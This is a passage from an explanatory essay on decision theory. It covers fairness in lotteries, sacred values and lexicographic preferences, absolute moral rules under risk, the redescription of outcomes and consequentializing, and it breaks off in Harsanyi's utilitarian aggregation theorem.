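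Another 46 people said in advance what should be done if one of their tickets won. In 57 per cent of cases, they asked for an equal division of their own tickets. This changes the overall chances, but some of them may not have noticed. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most people who switch follow a simple rule of treating equally deserving people equally whenever they make a decision. Several participants said they had revised their choices using the same reasoning as before.

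Something similar may happen in politics. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that voters may think it fair for everyone to have the same opportunity to buy disaster insurance, but after a flood, think it fair to help those who did not buy any. If people expect this help, fewer will buy insurance.

### Fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome defends independence by including unfairness in the description of an outcome. Ben goes without the treat whether the mother simply gives it to Abby or Abby wins it in a toss, but he is treated unfairly only in the first case. Broome counts these as two different outcomes because the unfairness is a good reason to prefer one to the other.

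Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 1 to either child getting the treat through a fair toss, and 0.6 to either child getting it because she picked that child. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and picking a child has a utility of 0.6. Her preference for the toss no longer violates independence. The two-line proof works only if the toss can lead to the same outcomes as picking a child, and on Broome's description it can't.

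This also answers Ben. Once Abby has won fairly, giving her the treat has a utility of 1, and another toss could only make things worse by depriving her of it. The mother therefore acts the same way in Broome's account as in Machina's. Machina lets the first toss change how she ranks the remaining outcomes, while Broome includes the toss in those outcomes.

Broome's description makes the utilities harder to measure. As with the unexpected flowers, nobody could offer the mother "Abby has the treat after a fair toss" for certain, because a toss with a certain result would not be fair. It also raises the question of how much a theorist may add to the description of an outcome.

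The results from San Diego put some limits on how outcomes can be described. For people who kept the families' overall chances equal, the outcome has to include whether each family had a fair chance in the whole procedure. For people who switched, it has to include whether they treated the families equally each time they made a decision. Only people who care about each decision have a reason to keep the right to revise, so offering that right is a way to find out which description fits a person.

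## What if a norm forbids trade-offs?

Machina's mother breaks the independence axiom because she cares about chances. People who treat a norm as absolute, such as never selling sacred land or never punishing the innocent, seem to break the continuity axiom instead. Under continuity, a benefit can outweigh any risk that is small enough.

Suppose a village owns some sacred land. An elder ranks outcomes first by how much of it the village keeps, and prefers more money only when the amount of land is the same. She would not give up a square metre for a billion dollars. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

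If land and money can both vary continuously, no function that gives each outcome a single number represents her ranking. Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For any amount of land, having it with a dollar must get a higher number than having it with no money. There is a gap between the two numbers.
2. Gaps for different amounts of land can't overlap, because she prefers slightly more land and no money to slightly less land and a dollar.
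3. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each amount of land needs a fraction of its own.
4. There are too few fractions. One can number them first, second, third and so on without missing any, but nobody can do this for all the points on a line.

Her preferences are still complete and transitive. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticised the assumption in finance textbooks that these two axioms guarantee a utility function.

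Ordinary numbers can represent the norm if it only distinguishes keeping all the land from selling any of it, and if outcomes are certain. Let m be the village's money in dollars. If selling has utility m/(m + 1), which is always below 1, and keeping has utility 1 + m/(m + 1), then keeping the land has the higher utility no matter how much money a sale would bring.

### The axiom that fails under risk

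This function no longer represents the elder's choices once she faces a gamble. Suppose she can either keep the land and gain no money, or accept a lottery in which the village keeps the land and gains 1,000 dollars with probability p, and otherwise loses the land. The function assigns these three outcomes utilities of 1, about 2 and 0, so she should accept once p is slightly above a half. But she refuses whenever p is below 1, because the lottery puts the land at risk, and accepts only when p is 1. Her choices violate continuity, which requires some p at which she is indifferent.

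In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) explains why giving the loss of the land a utility of minus infinity does not save the theory. Suppose a dying patient needs one of two medicines, one with a 20 per cent chance of killing him and the other with a 1 per cent chance. If a death counts as infinitely bad, so does any chance of one, and the two medicines are equally good under the theory.

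Melvin Hausner found a better solution in 1954. He gave up continuity and represented each outcome by a ranked list of utilities instead of one number. For the elder, the first entry could be −1 if the village loses the land and 0 if it doesn't, and the second could be the money. We calculate the expected value of each entry separately and compare the second entries only if the first ones are equal. A lottery with a 99 per cent chance of keeping the land and gaining 1,000 dollars then has the value (−0.01, 990), which is worse than (0, 0). The safer medicine also ranks above the riskier one, because its first entry is −0.01 and the other's is −0.2.

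The elder still satisfies independence. Mixing two options with the same third option shrinks the differences between them in both entries by the same factor, so the first entry that differs still favours the same option. Peter Fishburn gave a simpler derivation of such lists in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971).

### What people call sacred

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets such a value against something like money. The researchers asked 127 students from campus political groups about five routine purchases, such as food and legal services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.7 for the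 routine purchases and 4.5 for the taboo ones. Libertarians hardly objected to either, so communities differ in what they hold sacred.

In a second experiment, 228 people judged a hospital director. In some versions, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other hospital needs. In others, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. The table shows average outrage, again out of seven.

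| What the director chose | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

A director who chose to save Johnny over money still drew more outrage if he had thought about it for a long time. Lexicographic preferences can explain this. If a child's life comes first and money only breaks ties, the choice requires no thought, so hesitating shows that the director doesn't rank them that way. When he must choose between two children, the options tie on lives saved, and long thought shows that he takes both lives seriously.

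These are judgements about someone else's choice, however. Tetlock and colleagues themselves warn that people's own choices may not match what their community proclaims.

### Offering money for sacred land

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with much more at stake: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Absolutists, defined as those who rejected any trade-off over the issue however great the benefit to their people, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and at least 80 per cent of the refugees.

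Each participant responded to a hypothetical peace deal. A randomly chosen third got a compromise alone, another third got the same compromise with an added material benefit, and the rest got it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one set of deals for each group.

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
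| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

When the compromise came with a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists opposed it less, but absolutists reacted with more anger and disgust and more support for violent opposition.

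Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, although they added nothing material. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would not have taken in any refugees even without the concession. The concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger among the students and of joy at a suicide attack among the refugees, and cut the odds of strong support for violence among the settlers by three quarters. They did not make people more confident that the deal would work.

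Lexicographic preferences over land and money can't explain why money made things worse. An absolutist with such preferences would reject the deal with or without the billion dollars, but she would still find the paid version slightly better. A very large finite weight on the land can't explain it either, since extra money would still count in the deal's favour. The absolutists seem to have objected to selling as such. However, the study measured emotions and attitudes to violence, and no one had to accept or reject a real deal.

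Members of the same team have since found the effect elsewhere. In a summary that appeared in The Dish's blog post *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran reported research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians as well as Israelis and Palestinians. Material offers could backfire over religious matters such as Shariah law, and over issues with no religious origin, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability.

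### Absolute rules under risk

Some philosophers think certain rules are absolute, whatever people actually prefer. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. But a court is never quite certain of guilt, and Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every way of applying such a rule to uncertain cases has unacceptable results.

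If a rule forbids any chance of punishing an innocent person, as Hausner's lists imply when that wrong comes first, courts can't convict anyone. An absolute duty to keep promises would be even more restrictive, because almost anything a person does might break a promise she has forgotten. A rule that applies only when a violation is certain would hardly ever apply. The obvious compromise is to forbid an act only when the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold.

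Smith and Jackson (2006) raised a difficulty for thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, which we can illustrate with two verdicts. Suppose a judge may convict only if she is at least 95 per cent certain of guilt, and she is 96 per cent certain about each of two unrelated defendants. Each conviction meets the standard, but the probability that both are correct is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. If the same standard applies to the pair, she may convict either defendant but not both.

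She could reply that only single acts have to pass. In Smith and Jackson's example, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He is allowed to kill a skier who is attacking deliberately but not one who doesn't know about the danger, and he isn't sure which kind each skier is. If only single acts count, he might be allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets but forbidden to shoot both with one. Likewise, the judge could convict both defendants with two signatures but not with one.

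Another reply accepts that the limit covers a whole series of acts. Huemer objects that a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need about 99 per cent certainty in the next trial, while a new juror would need only 95 per cent. If verdicts by other juries count too, no large society could have criminal courts. Even if each conviction is 99.9 per cent certain, the probability that all of them are correct falls below 95 per cent after 52 convictions.

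Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose applying the threshold to each possible victim instead. Neither defendant faces more than a 4 per cent risk of wrongful punishment, so the judge may convict both. The problem returns if one person is on trial for two unrelated crimes. Huemer also describes a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant, or destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold of 10 per cent per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk of being killed is only 10 per cent.

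Making the rule about intentions doesn't remove the question of probability. Such a rule would allow the judge to punish, since the judge doesn't intend to punish anyone innocent. But a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could also say he doesn't intend to harm anyone innocent, because his plan would work just as well if everyone in the city were a soldier. To condemn him, the rule has to cover people he has good reason to think are innocent, so it must specify how probable their innocence has to be.

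Thresholds also seem arbitrary, though Tarsney tries to derive one in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Suppose a man would rather watch a match but is unsure whether he promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better, and breaking one worse, than anything he could do without having promised. If the probability that he promised is at least one half, helping is at least as likely as watching the match to reach any given level of goodness, so he should help. But this depends on counting a kept promise as supremely good. If acquitting an innocent person merely avoids a wrong, the same reasoning gives a judge no threshold short of certainty.

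### Ignoring small risks

Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), argues that absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance. He keeps the ranked lists but excludes outcomes with negligible probability. A person may then drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, despite the tiny chance of killing someone on the way.

Martin Smith shows that whether a norm permits a risky act can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose the norm lets us ignore risks below one in 5 million, and we give a friend a pill from a pile of 10 million headache pills, ten of which are poisoned. If we count "the friend takes a poisoned pill" as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and giving the pill is wrong. If we count each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and we may ignore them all.

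He therefore proposes to ignore risks that are abnormal rather than improbable, meaning those that would need a special explanation if they happened. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive would need such an explanation, but picking a poisoned pill from the pile would not. The possibility that at least one of two things happens is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if each of two wrongful convictions would be abnormal enough to ignore, the judge may ignore the possibility that either is wrong. This solves the problem of the two verdicts, but the same reasoning would let the judge ignore the possibility of any error in a million verdicts, even though some of them are almost certainly wrong.

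Expected utility can also represent an absolute prohibition without giving up continuity, at least when the violation is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes one such approach, developed by Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) in *Axiological absolutism and risk* and by others. Suppose that saving more lives brings the utility ever closer to 100 but never beyond it, and that killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. Killing someone for certain is then wrong however many lives it saves, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be acceptable. Each outcome still has a single utility, as in ordinary expected-utility theory.

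The upper limit also causes problems, because additional lives count for almost nothing near it. It also restricts how many people courts can convict. If each wrongful conviction reduces utility by another 1,000, the risk of error in three convictions at 96 per cent certainty reduces expected utility by 120, more than any benefit could offset.

### An absolute value or a very large one?

Huemer prefers to give the prohibition a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of violating it counts as p × W. We can't tell from refusals alone whether a person gives a prohibition a finite weight or absolute priority. Someone who turns down a billion dollars for sacred land may give the land absolute priority, or it may be worth more than a billion dollars to her. If W is finite, the risks a person accepts put an upper limit on it. A person who drives to the pharmacy for headache medicine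 at a one-in-10-million risk of killing someone counts a death as at most 10 million times as bad as the headache.

Some evidence suggests that people who call a value absolute will compromise. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept taboo trade-offs when someone presents them as routine or as a choice between two sacred values. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that after an Israeli apology for 1948, "we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". They conclude that sacred values need not have infinite value. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* examined 256 possible deals using representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians, and found 55 that both publics valued above the status quo. However, a public can favour a deal that its absolutists reject, so this finding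 is only weak evidence about whether absolutists compromise.

A better test would vary the probability of a violation. Suppose we offer people a prize that isn't money, since money may cause offence. One person considers the violation 100 times as bad as the prize is good. Another puts avoiding the violation first and considers the prize only to break ties. A third does the same but ignores risks below 1 per cent.

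| Offer | Finite weight | Ranked list | List that ignores small risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize for certain, 10% risk of violation | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The prize for certain, 0.1% risk | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| A 1% chance of the prize, 0.1% risk | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The last offer is a 1 per cent chance of receiving the first one. The independence axiom implies that anyone who refuses the first should also refuse the last, and only the person who ignores small risks refuses the first but accepts the last. The deals that Ginges and colleagues described would have violated the sacred value for certain, and all three people would refuse a prize on those terms.

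## Can any behaviour be redescribed as maximising expected utility?

The person who refuses a risk of 10 per cent but accepts a hundredth of the same gamble violates independence only if breaking the norm counts as the same outcome in both cases. If "a violation that I could reasonably ignore" is a separate outcome with its own utility, the inconsistency disappears. The choices of the guest who leaves the last apple and the mother who tosses a coin can be redescribed in the same way. If every choice can be redescribed like this, expected utility theory rules out no behaviour.

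### A utility function for anything

It does work for everyone if an outcome can be a whole history, including everything the person did. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proved this for artificial agents. He wanted to know how agents behave if they maximise a utility calculated from their entire history, and found that they have no characteristic behaviour, because every agent is one of them. The construction has three steps:

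1. List what the agent does in every situation, given everything that has happened so far.
2. Give a utility of 1 to every history in which all of the agent's acts match the list.
3. Give a utility of 0 to every other history.

The agent then maximises expected utility by doing what it was going to do anyway. The recipe also covers people, including the woman who pays three fees to end up with the option she started with. Requiring that her behaviour be the only optimal one would not exclude her, because any deterministic behaviour is the unique best solution to some control problem (*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, 2024).

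Such a function can't predict anything, because whoever writes it has to know already what the agent will do. Suppose the bystander has fined two stingy dividers, and we want to predict whether she will fine a third. A list on which she fines him and a list on which she lets him off both fit her past choices perfectly.

She also can't use the function to decide what to do, because the highest-scoring action is whichever one she is going to take. If she had done something else, we would have written a different list, and she would still have scored 1.

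The function doesn't even represent her preferences. She prefers a fair split to a stingy one followed by a fine. But both histories have a utility of 1, because she acts as listed in each, doing nothing in the first and paying in the second.

In *Altruism and morality*, Hodgson (2025) concludes that no evidence could refute utility maximisation. If someone prefers an option worth 4 dollars to one worth 5, an economist can always suppose that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. Hodgson adds that the successful predictions economists credit to the theory come from further assumptions about what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point under the heading "Coherence alone is not informative".

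Any behaviour can be redescribed as maximising expected utility if theorists may choose the outcomes after seeing the data, but not if they must choose them beforehand. Eighteen of Andreoni and Miller's students violated the consistency axioms. Some participants in San Diego violated independence by turning down 5 dollars for a poor family to keep the chances equal. These results count against a utility function because the experimenters had already settled what the outcomes were.

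### Which differences may count?

John Broome wanted a rule for deciding which redescriptions are legitimate. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home out of fear of the mountains. These preferences are circular, but they make sense if "staying at home" is treated as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice.

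Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, contrasts Maurice with Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. We can make his preferences transitive in the same way, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. This works for any circular preferences, so if we allowed it, transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

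Broome's principle of individuation treats two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference between them could justify a rational person in preferring one. Under this principle, Maurice can distinguish his two ways of staying at home if one of them really is cowardly, but Herb cannot distinguish his two Fiats, because the return is the same.

Broome's principle conflicts with a view that many decision theorists take from David Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself and reason requires only consistency. The principle requires us to judge whether individual preferences are rational before we can check whether they are consistent, and that judgement is often hard to make. In a variant of the example, Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly if he had just refused to climb one. Filipović argues that the principle is circular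 here. To know whether Maurice may distinguish the outcomes, we need to know whether feeling silly makes one of them worse, and we can't settle that without deciding whether it is rational for him to mind.

James Dreier proposed a test that leaves the judgement to Maurice. We ask him to compare mountaineering with staying at home as it would be if Rome were the alternative. If cowardice is what bothers him, he will prefer to stay at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test can examine the wrong option. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she avoids Rome because being there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. We therefore need to split Rome into two outcomes, but asking about staying at home does not reveal this. To be safe, we would have to ask about each option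 paired with each alternative, which turns three outcomes into six.

Broome's principle helps to decide whether a person is rational, but to predict behaviour we need to know what the person cares about, even if he has no good reason to care. A man may have no good reason to avoid being the thirteenth guest at a table, but he may still refuse every time. If we observe that he cares about the number, we can predict what he does with a utility function that counts thirteen at table as a separate outcome.

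### Options that nobody could offer

Dreier's test involves a choice Maurice could never face, since Rome can't be the only alternative to staying at home if he is also being asked about mountaineering. Redescription regularly produces impossible choices like this. The villager who tosses a coin to decide whether Marco or Piero does guard duty cares about the outcome "Marco goes after a fair toss". Completeness requires her to rank every lottery over her outcomes, including one that yields this outcome for certain, even though a fair toss can't guarantee that Marco goes. She also has to rank a lottery in which Marco goes unfairly although the procedure treated both men equally.

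Because nobody can offer her such lotteries, her choices only partly determine her utilities. The villager could compare holding a fair toss with other options, such as taking a bribe to pick one of the men. Those comparisons would determine the average utility of the two fair outcomes, but not the utility of each. If the average is 1, utilities of 1 and 1 fit her choices as well as 1.2 and 0.8.

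We could ask her to imagine the impossible options and report her preferences, but then the representation would rest partly on reports that nobody can check. Broome draws the stronger conclusion that if rationality only requires preferences to be consistent, and any outcome may be split, then the axioms put no limit on preferences between options people can actually face.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids some of this trouble. In it, people have preferences over propositions, which they can be glad or sorry to learn are true. "Marco went after a fair toss" can be one of these propositions whether or not anyone can bring it about for certain. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) adds propositions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two patients, Ann and Bob, need the same kidney. Ann getting it is better news if Bob would have got it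 had a coin landed the other way. A person can thus maximise desirability, as Jeffrey defines it, and still strictly prefer the toss.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't regard this as a defence of expected utility. They show that, within Jeffrey's theory, expected utility requires two further assumptions: a form of independence, and the claim that only what actually happens matters. They deny that reason requires either. To apply their theory, one must still specify which unrealised possibilities a person cares about, so the problem of redescription arises there instead.

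### Building duties into the outcomes

Moral philosophers redescribe moral theories in a similar way. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialise" another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism classes the same acts as right. Dreier does this by counting whatever is relevant about an act under the theory as part of the act's outcome. For example, if the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome.

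A single ranking of outcomes for everybody often cannot reproduce people's moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think Abe should keep his promise, although two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentialisers therefore let each person have a separate ranking. Abe's ranking places breaking his own promise below two promises being broken by others, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. Douglas Portmore connects such rankings to what the agent has most reason to prefer, so that they do not depend only on the verdicts they are meant to reproduce.

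A purely mechanical version of the programme resembles the list of histories. It ranks the outcome of every permitted act above that of every forbidden one, and so restates the original theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same trick works in reverse. A Kantian could say that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, and so turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory. Some philosophers accept the mechanical version as a tool. Seth Lazar applies decision theory to the ranking to work out what a theory of duties implies when people are uncertain.

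Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that the programme can't absorb every moral theory. He proves that a theory's verdicts come from exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which outcomes are right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong on some menu, the second is never right on a menu that contains the first.

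A duty to keep one's own promises violates agent neutrality. According to Brown, giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes doesn't help, because many sets of rankings fit the same moral verdicts equally well, so there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise. This objection matters less for expected utility theory, which does not assume that people share a utility function.

Absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. If a theory forbids every violation of a right, someone who can't avoid violating some right has only wrong options, but a finite ranking always has at least one option at the top. Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible. Martin Peterson would allow the ranking to be circular, so that each option is outranked by another, but no utility function can represent a circular ranking.

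Dominance is the condition most closely related to the problems with norms. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best alternative. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the threshold falls to 80, so the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No single ranking of the outcomes is consistent with these results, just as no single ranking of taking an apple and taking nothing fits the polite guest's choices.

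Brown thinks these limits help consequentialism, because a theory that could accommodate every rival would have no content. He considers only acts with known outcomes, and risk adds further limits. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying as an infinite disvalue that each person assigns to her own lies. As the example of the two medicines showed, such a person could not prefer a 1 per cent risk of lying to a 20 per cent risk.

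Amartya Sen helped develop person-relative rankings in the early 1980s, but he has long resisted the idea that a ranking explains a choice just because it fits that choice. Hodgson quotes his 1977 complaint about explaining behaviour by preferences that are "in turn defined only by behavior". The guest who leaves the last apple may well want it. If we give "an apple, rudely taken" a low utility, the function correctly records that she leaves it, but no longer shows that she gave up something she wanted in order to follow a rule.

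### What a rival theory has to specify

Explaining what people do instead of maximising expected utility is harder than denying that a norm is about expected utility. A rival theory has to fix the outcomes in advance, or its supporters can redescribe them as freely as anyone else. It also needs a rule for lotteries and a rule for sequences of choices. Finally, some possible data must fit the theory but not a utility function with richer outcomes.

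Rank-dependent utility comes closest to meeting these demands. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known evidence for it in 1953. In the version that Bradley and Stefánsson use, someone draws one of 100 tickets and wins an amount in pounds.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: gamble | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| First choice: safe option | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
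| Second choice: gamble | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Second choice: safer option | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so under independence those tickets should not affect her decision. Without them the two choices are identical, so she should choose the same way in both.

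Rank-dependent utility starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds the gain in utility from each prize to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that better prize. Suppose the weight for a probability p is p to the power of 1.2, and each extra pound adds the same utility. The first gamble is then worth about 2,398, slightly less than the certain 2,400. The second gamble is worth about 661, slightly more than the safer option's 658, so the same exponent accounts for both choices.

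A richer utility function can fit them too. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 pounds may cause regret, so it could count as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. To test this explanation, we could let a machine pick the option and ask people only which one they hope for. They would have no decision to regret, so the pattern should disappear if regret explains it.

The formula also needs a rule for sequences of choices, because it doesn't determine what a person will do when she can revise an earlier choice. Suppose a woman with these weights has taken the safe option in the first choice, and then learns that her ticket is one of the first 34. She can keep the 2,400 pounds or switch to a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of winning 2,500, which is now worth 2,412 under the formula. She may switch, stick to her plan as Machina's mother does, or foresee the temptation and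 try to prevent it.

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst result, is a complete rule for choosing between single lotteries. It is easy to test because it treats a 1 per cent chance of disaster the same as a 99 per cent chance. Side constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, are less fully specified, because applying them also requires a threshold for risk and a decision about whether it covers single acts or a whole series.

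None of these patterns explains every norm. As Bradley and Stefánsson note, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility, a rank-dependent theory, never ranks a lottery above its best prize. It therefore gives the villager no reason to toss a coin between two men she would be equally willing to send. Maximin doesn't either, since the worst result is the same with or without the toss. Saito's formula does give her a reason, because it also gives weight to equality between people's expected payoffs.

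The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List (not the List of the dictator experiments) propose a reason-based account, in which a person considers certain properties of each option. The menu can affect both which properties an option has and which of them matter to her. The guest weighs the properties "is an apple" and "is the last one". The account describes menu dependence well, but it deals with choices from menus, so it needs additional rules for lotteries and sequences. It also needs a list of relevant properties set in advance, or it will be as flexible as free redescription.

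*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) shows how a related theory can make a definite prediction. A selfish man can keep his money in a moderately risky form, make a safe donation or make a very risky one. If he is offered only one of the donations, he keeps the money, and he can claim to like risk if the donation is safe or to dislike risk if it is very risky. If he is offered both, he has no excuse left, because one of them will fit whichever attitude to risk he claims. He may then give, which no single ranking of the three options predicts.

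The table sets out what each theory still has to supply.

| Theory | Outcomes fixed in advance | Rule for lotteries | Rule for sequences | Data that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | Yes, as prizes | Yes | To be added | Allais's pattern without any chance of regret |
| Maximin | Yes, ranked from best to worst | Yes | To be added | Indifference to how likely the worst result is |
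| Side constraints | Only if violations are defined | Needs a threshold for risk | Single acts or whole series? | Refusal however large the benefit |
| Reason-based choice | Only if the properties are listed | To be added | To be added | Predicted switches when the menu changes |

### Tests for a useful representation

Redescribing behaviour as maximising expected utility can be useful if the utility function has few adjustable numbers, someone can measure them separately from the behaviour in question, and the function succeeds in new cases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe utilities to a system to the extent that this helps predict its behaviour. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) treats utility functions as competing hypotheses about behaviour, and gives little initial probability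 to those made to fit one agent. A utility function that only lists which of two options an agent chose on each of twenty occasions needs twenty entries, as many as there are choices to explain.

For punishment, the Fehr–Schmidt function passes the first two tests, using two numbers per person taken from ultimatum games. It did fairly well in one new case, the bystanders in Zurich, but failed when the bystander had as much money as the dictator. A retributive function needs to be tested in the same way. We could measure R, the value a person places on an offender's loss, by raising the price of secret punishment until she stops punishing, then use R to predict what she will pay to punish in another game. R may not be stable enough for this, since many of the people Claessens and colleagues tested fitted no simple pattern.

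Fair lotteries allow a sharper test. Suppose someone would give up to 5 dollars of a donation to give two families equal chances rather than chances of 90 and 10 per cent. If unfairness grows in proportion to the gap between the chances, she should give up to 1.25 dollars to avoid chances of 60 and 40 per cent. If it grows with the square of the gap, as in Miao and Zhong's model, she should give up only about 31 cents. Broome's description of the outcomes is compatible with both amounts, so it makes no prediction without a rule like one of these.

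The obvious way to redescribe sacred values is to count "land sold for money" as a worse outcome than "land given up". This would explain why the offer of a billion dollars a year made the absolutists among the settlers angrier. It adds one number to the utility function, which a survey could measure by offering the same money either as payment for the land or as compensation for something unrelated to it. Absolutists who object to selling should be less angry at the second offer. If they are just as angry, they were not objecting to the sale.

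## If utilities are added up, does the wish to punish count?

Suppose researchers have measured R, the value the bystander in the first example places on an offender's loss, and R correctly predicts when she will pay to punish. A government choosing penalties still has to decide how much weight, if any, to give R.

Utilitarians judge a penalty by its effect on total utility, so they have to decide whose utility to count and whether to count all of it.

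### Whose utility, and what kind?

Utilitarians give standing to everyone who has interests, meaning that those interests enter the decision, and they count equal interests equally. The offender's pain counts as much as the same pain in his victim, and a foreigner's as much as a neighbour's. Bentham included animals because they can suffer. So a utilitarian can't ignore the offender's pain on the ground that he deserves it, and it seems she can't ignore an onlooker's satisfaction merely because it is unattractive.

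Bentham and Mill counted pleasure and pain, whereas many later utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences. Suppose a woman wants a swindler to go to prison. Her preference is satisfied if he goes, even if she never hears of it and so gets no pleasure from it. A false newspaper report that he has gone would please her without satisfying her preference. If pleasing onlookers were the only aim of punishment, a utilitarian who counted pleasure should fake punishments, because that would please the public and spare the offender.

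*Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist Harsanyi, rejects the pleasure view partly because people want real success and real love, not just a convincing illusion of them. He proposes counting informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. If a woman wants a man in prison only because she wrongly thinks he is guilty, her wish is not an informed preference. But some people would still want a guilty man to suffer even if they knew everything about him and about the effects of punishment.

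### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities up that starts from expected utility theory. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The social ranking of lotteries, which a moral observer would use to judge them for everyone, satisfies the axioms too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking is also indifferent.

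It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

We can see why by returning to Abby and Ben, the children whose mother had a treat to give. Suppose each child's utility is 1 with a treat and 0 without. One coin toss gives both children a treat or neither. Another gives a single treat to the winner. Each child has an expected utility of ½ in both tosses and is indifferent between them, so the social ranking must be indifferent as well. Since that ranking follows expected utility,

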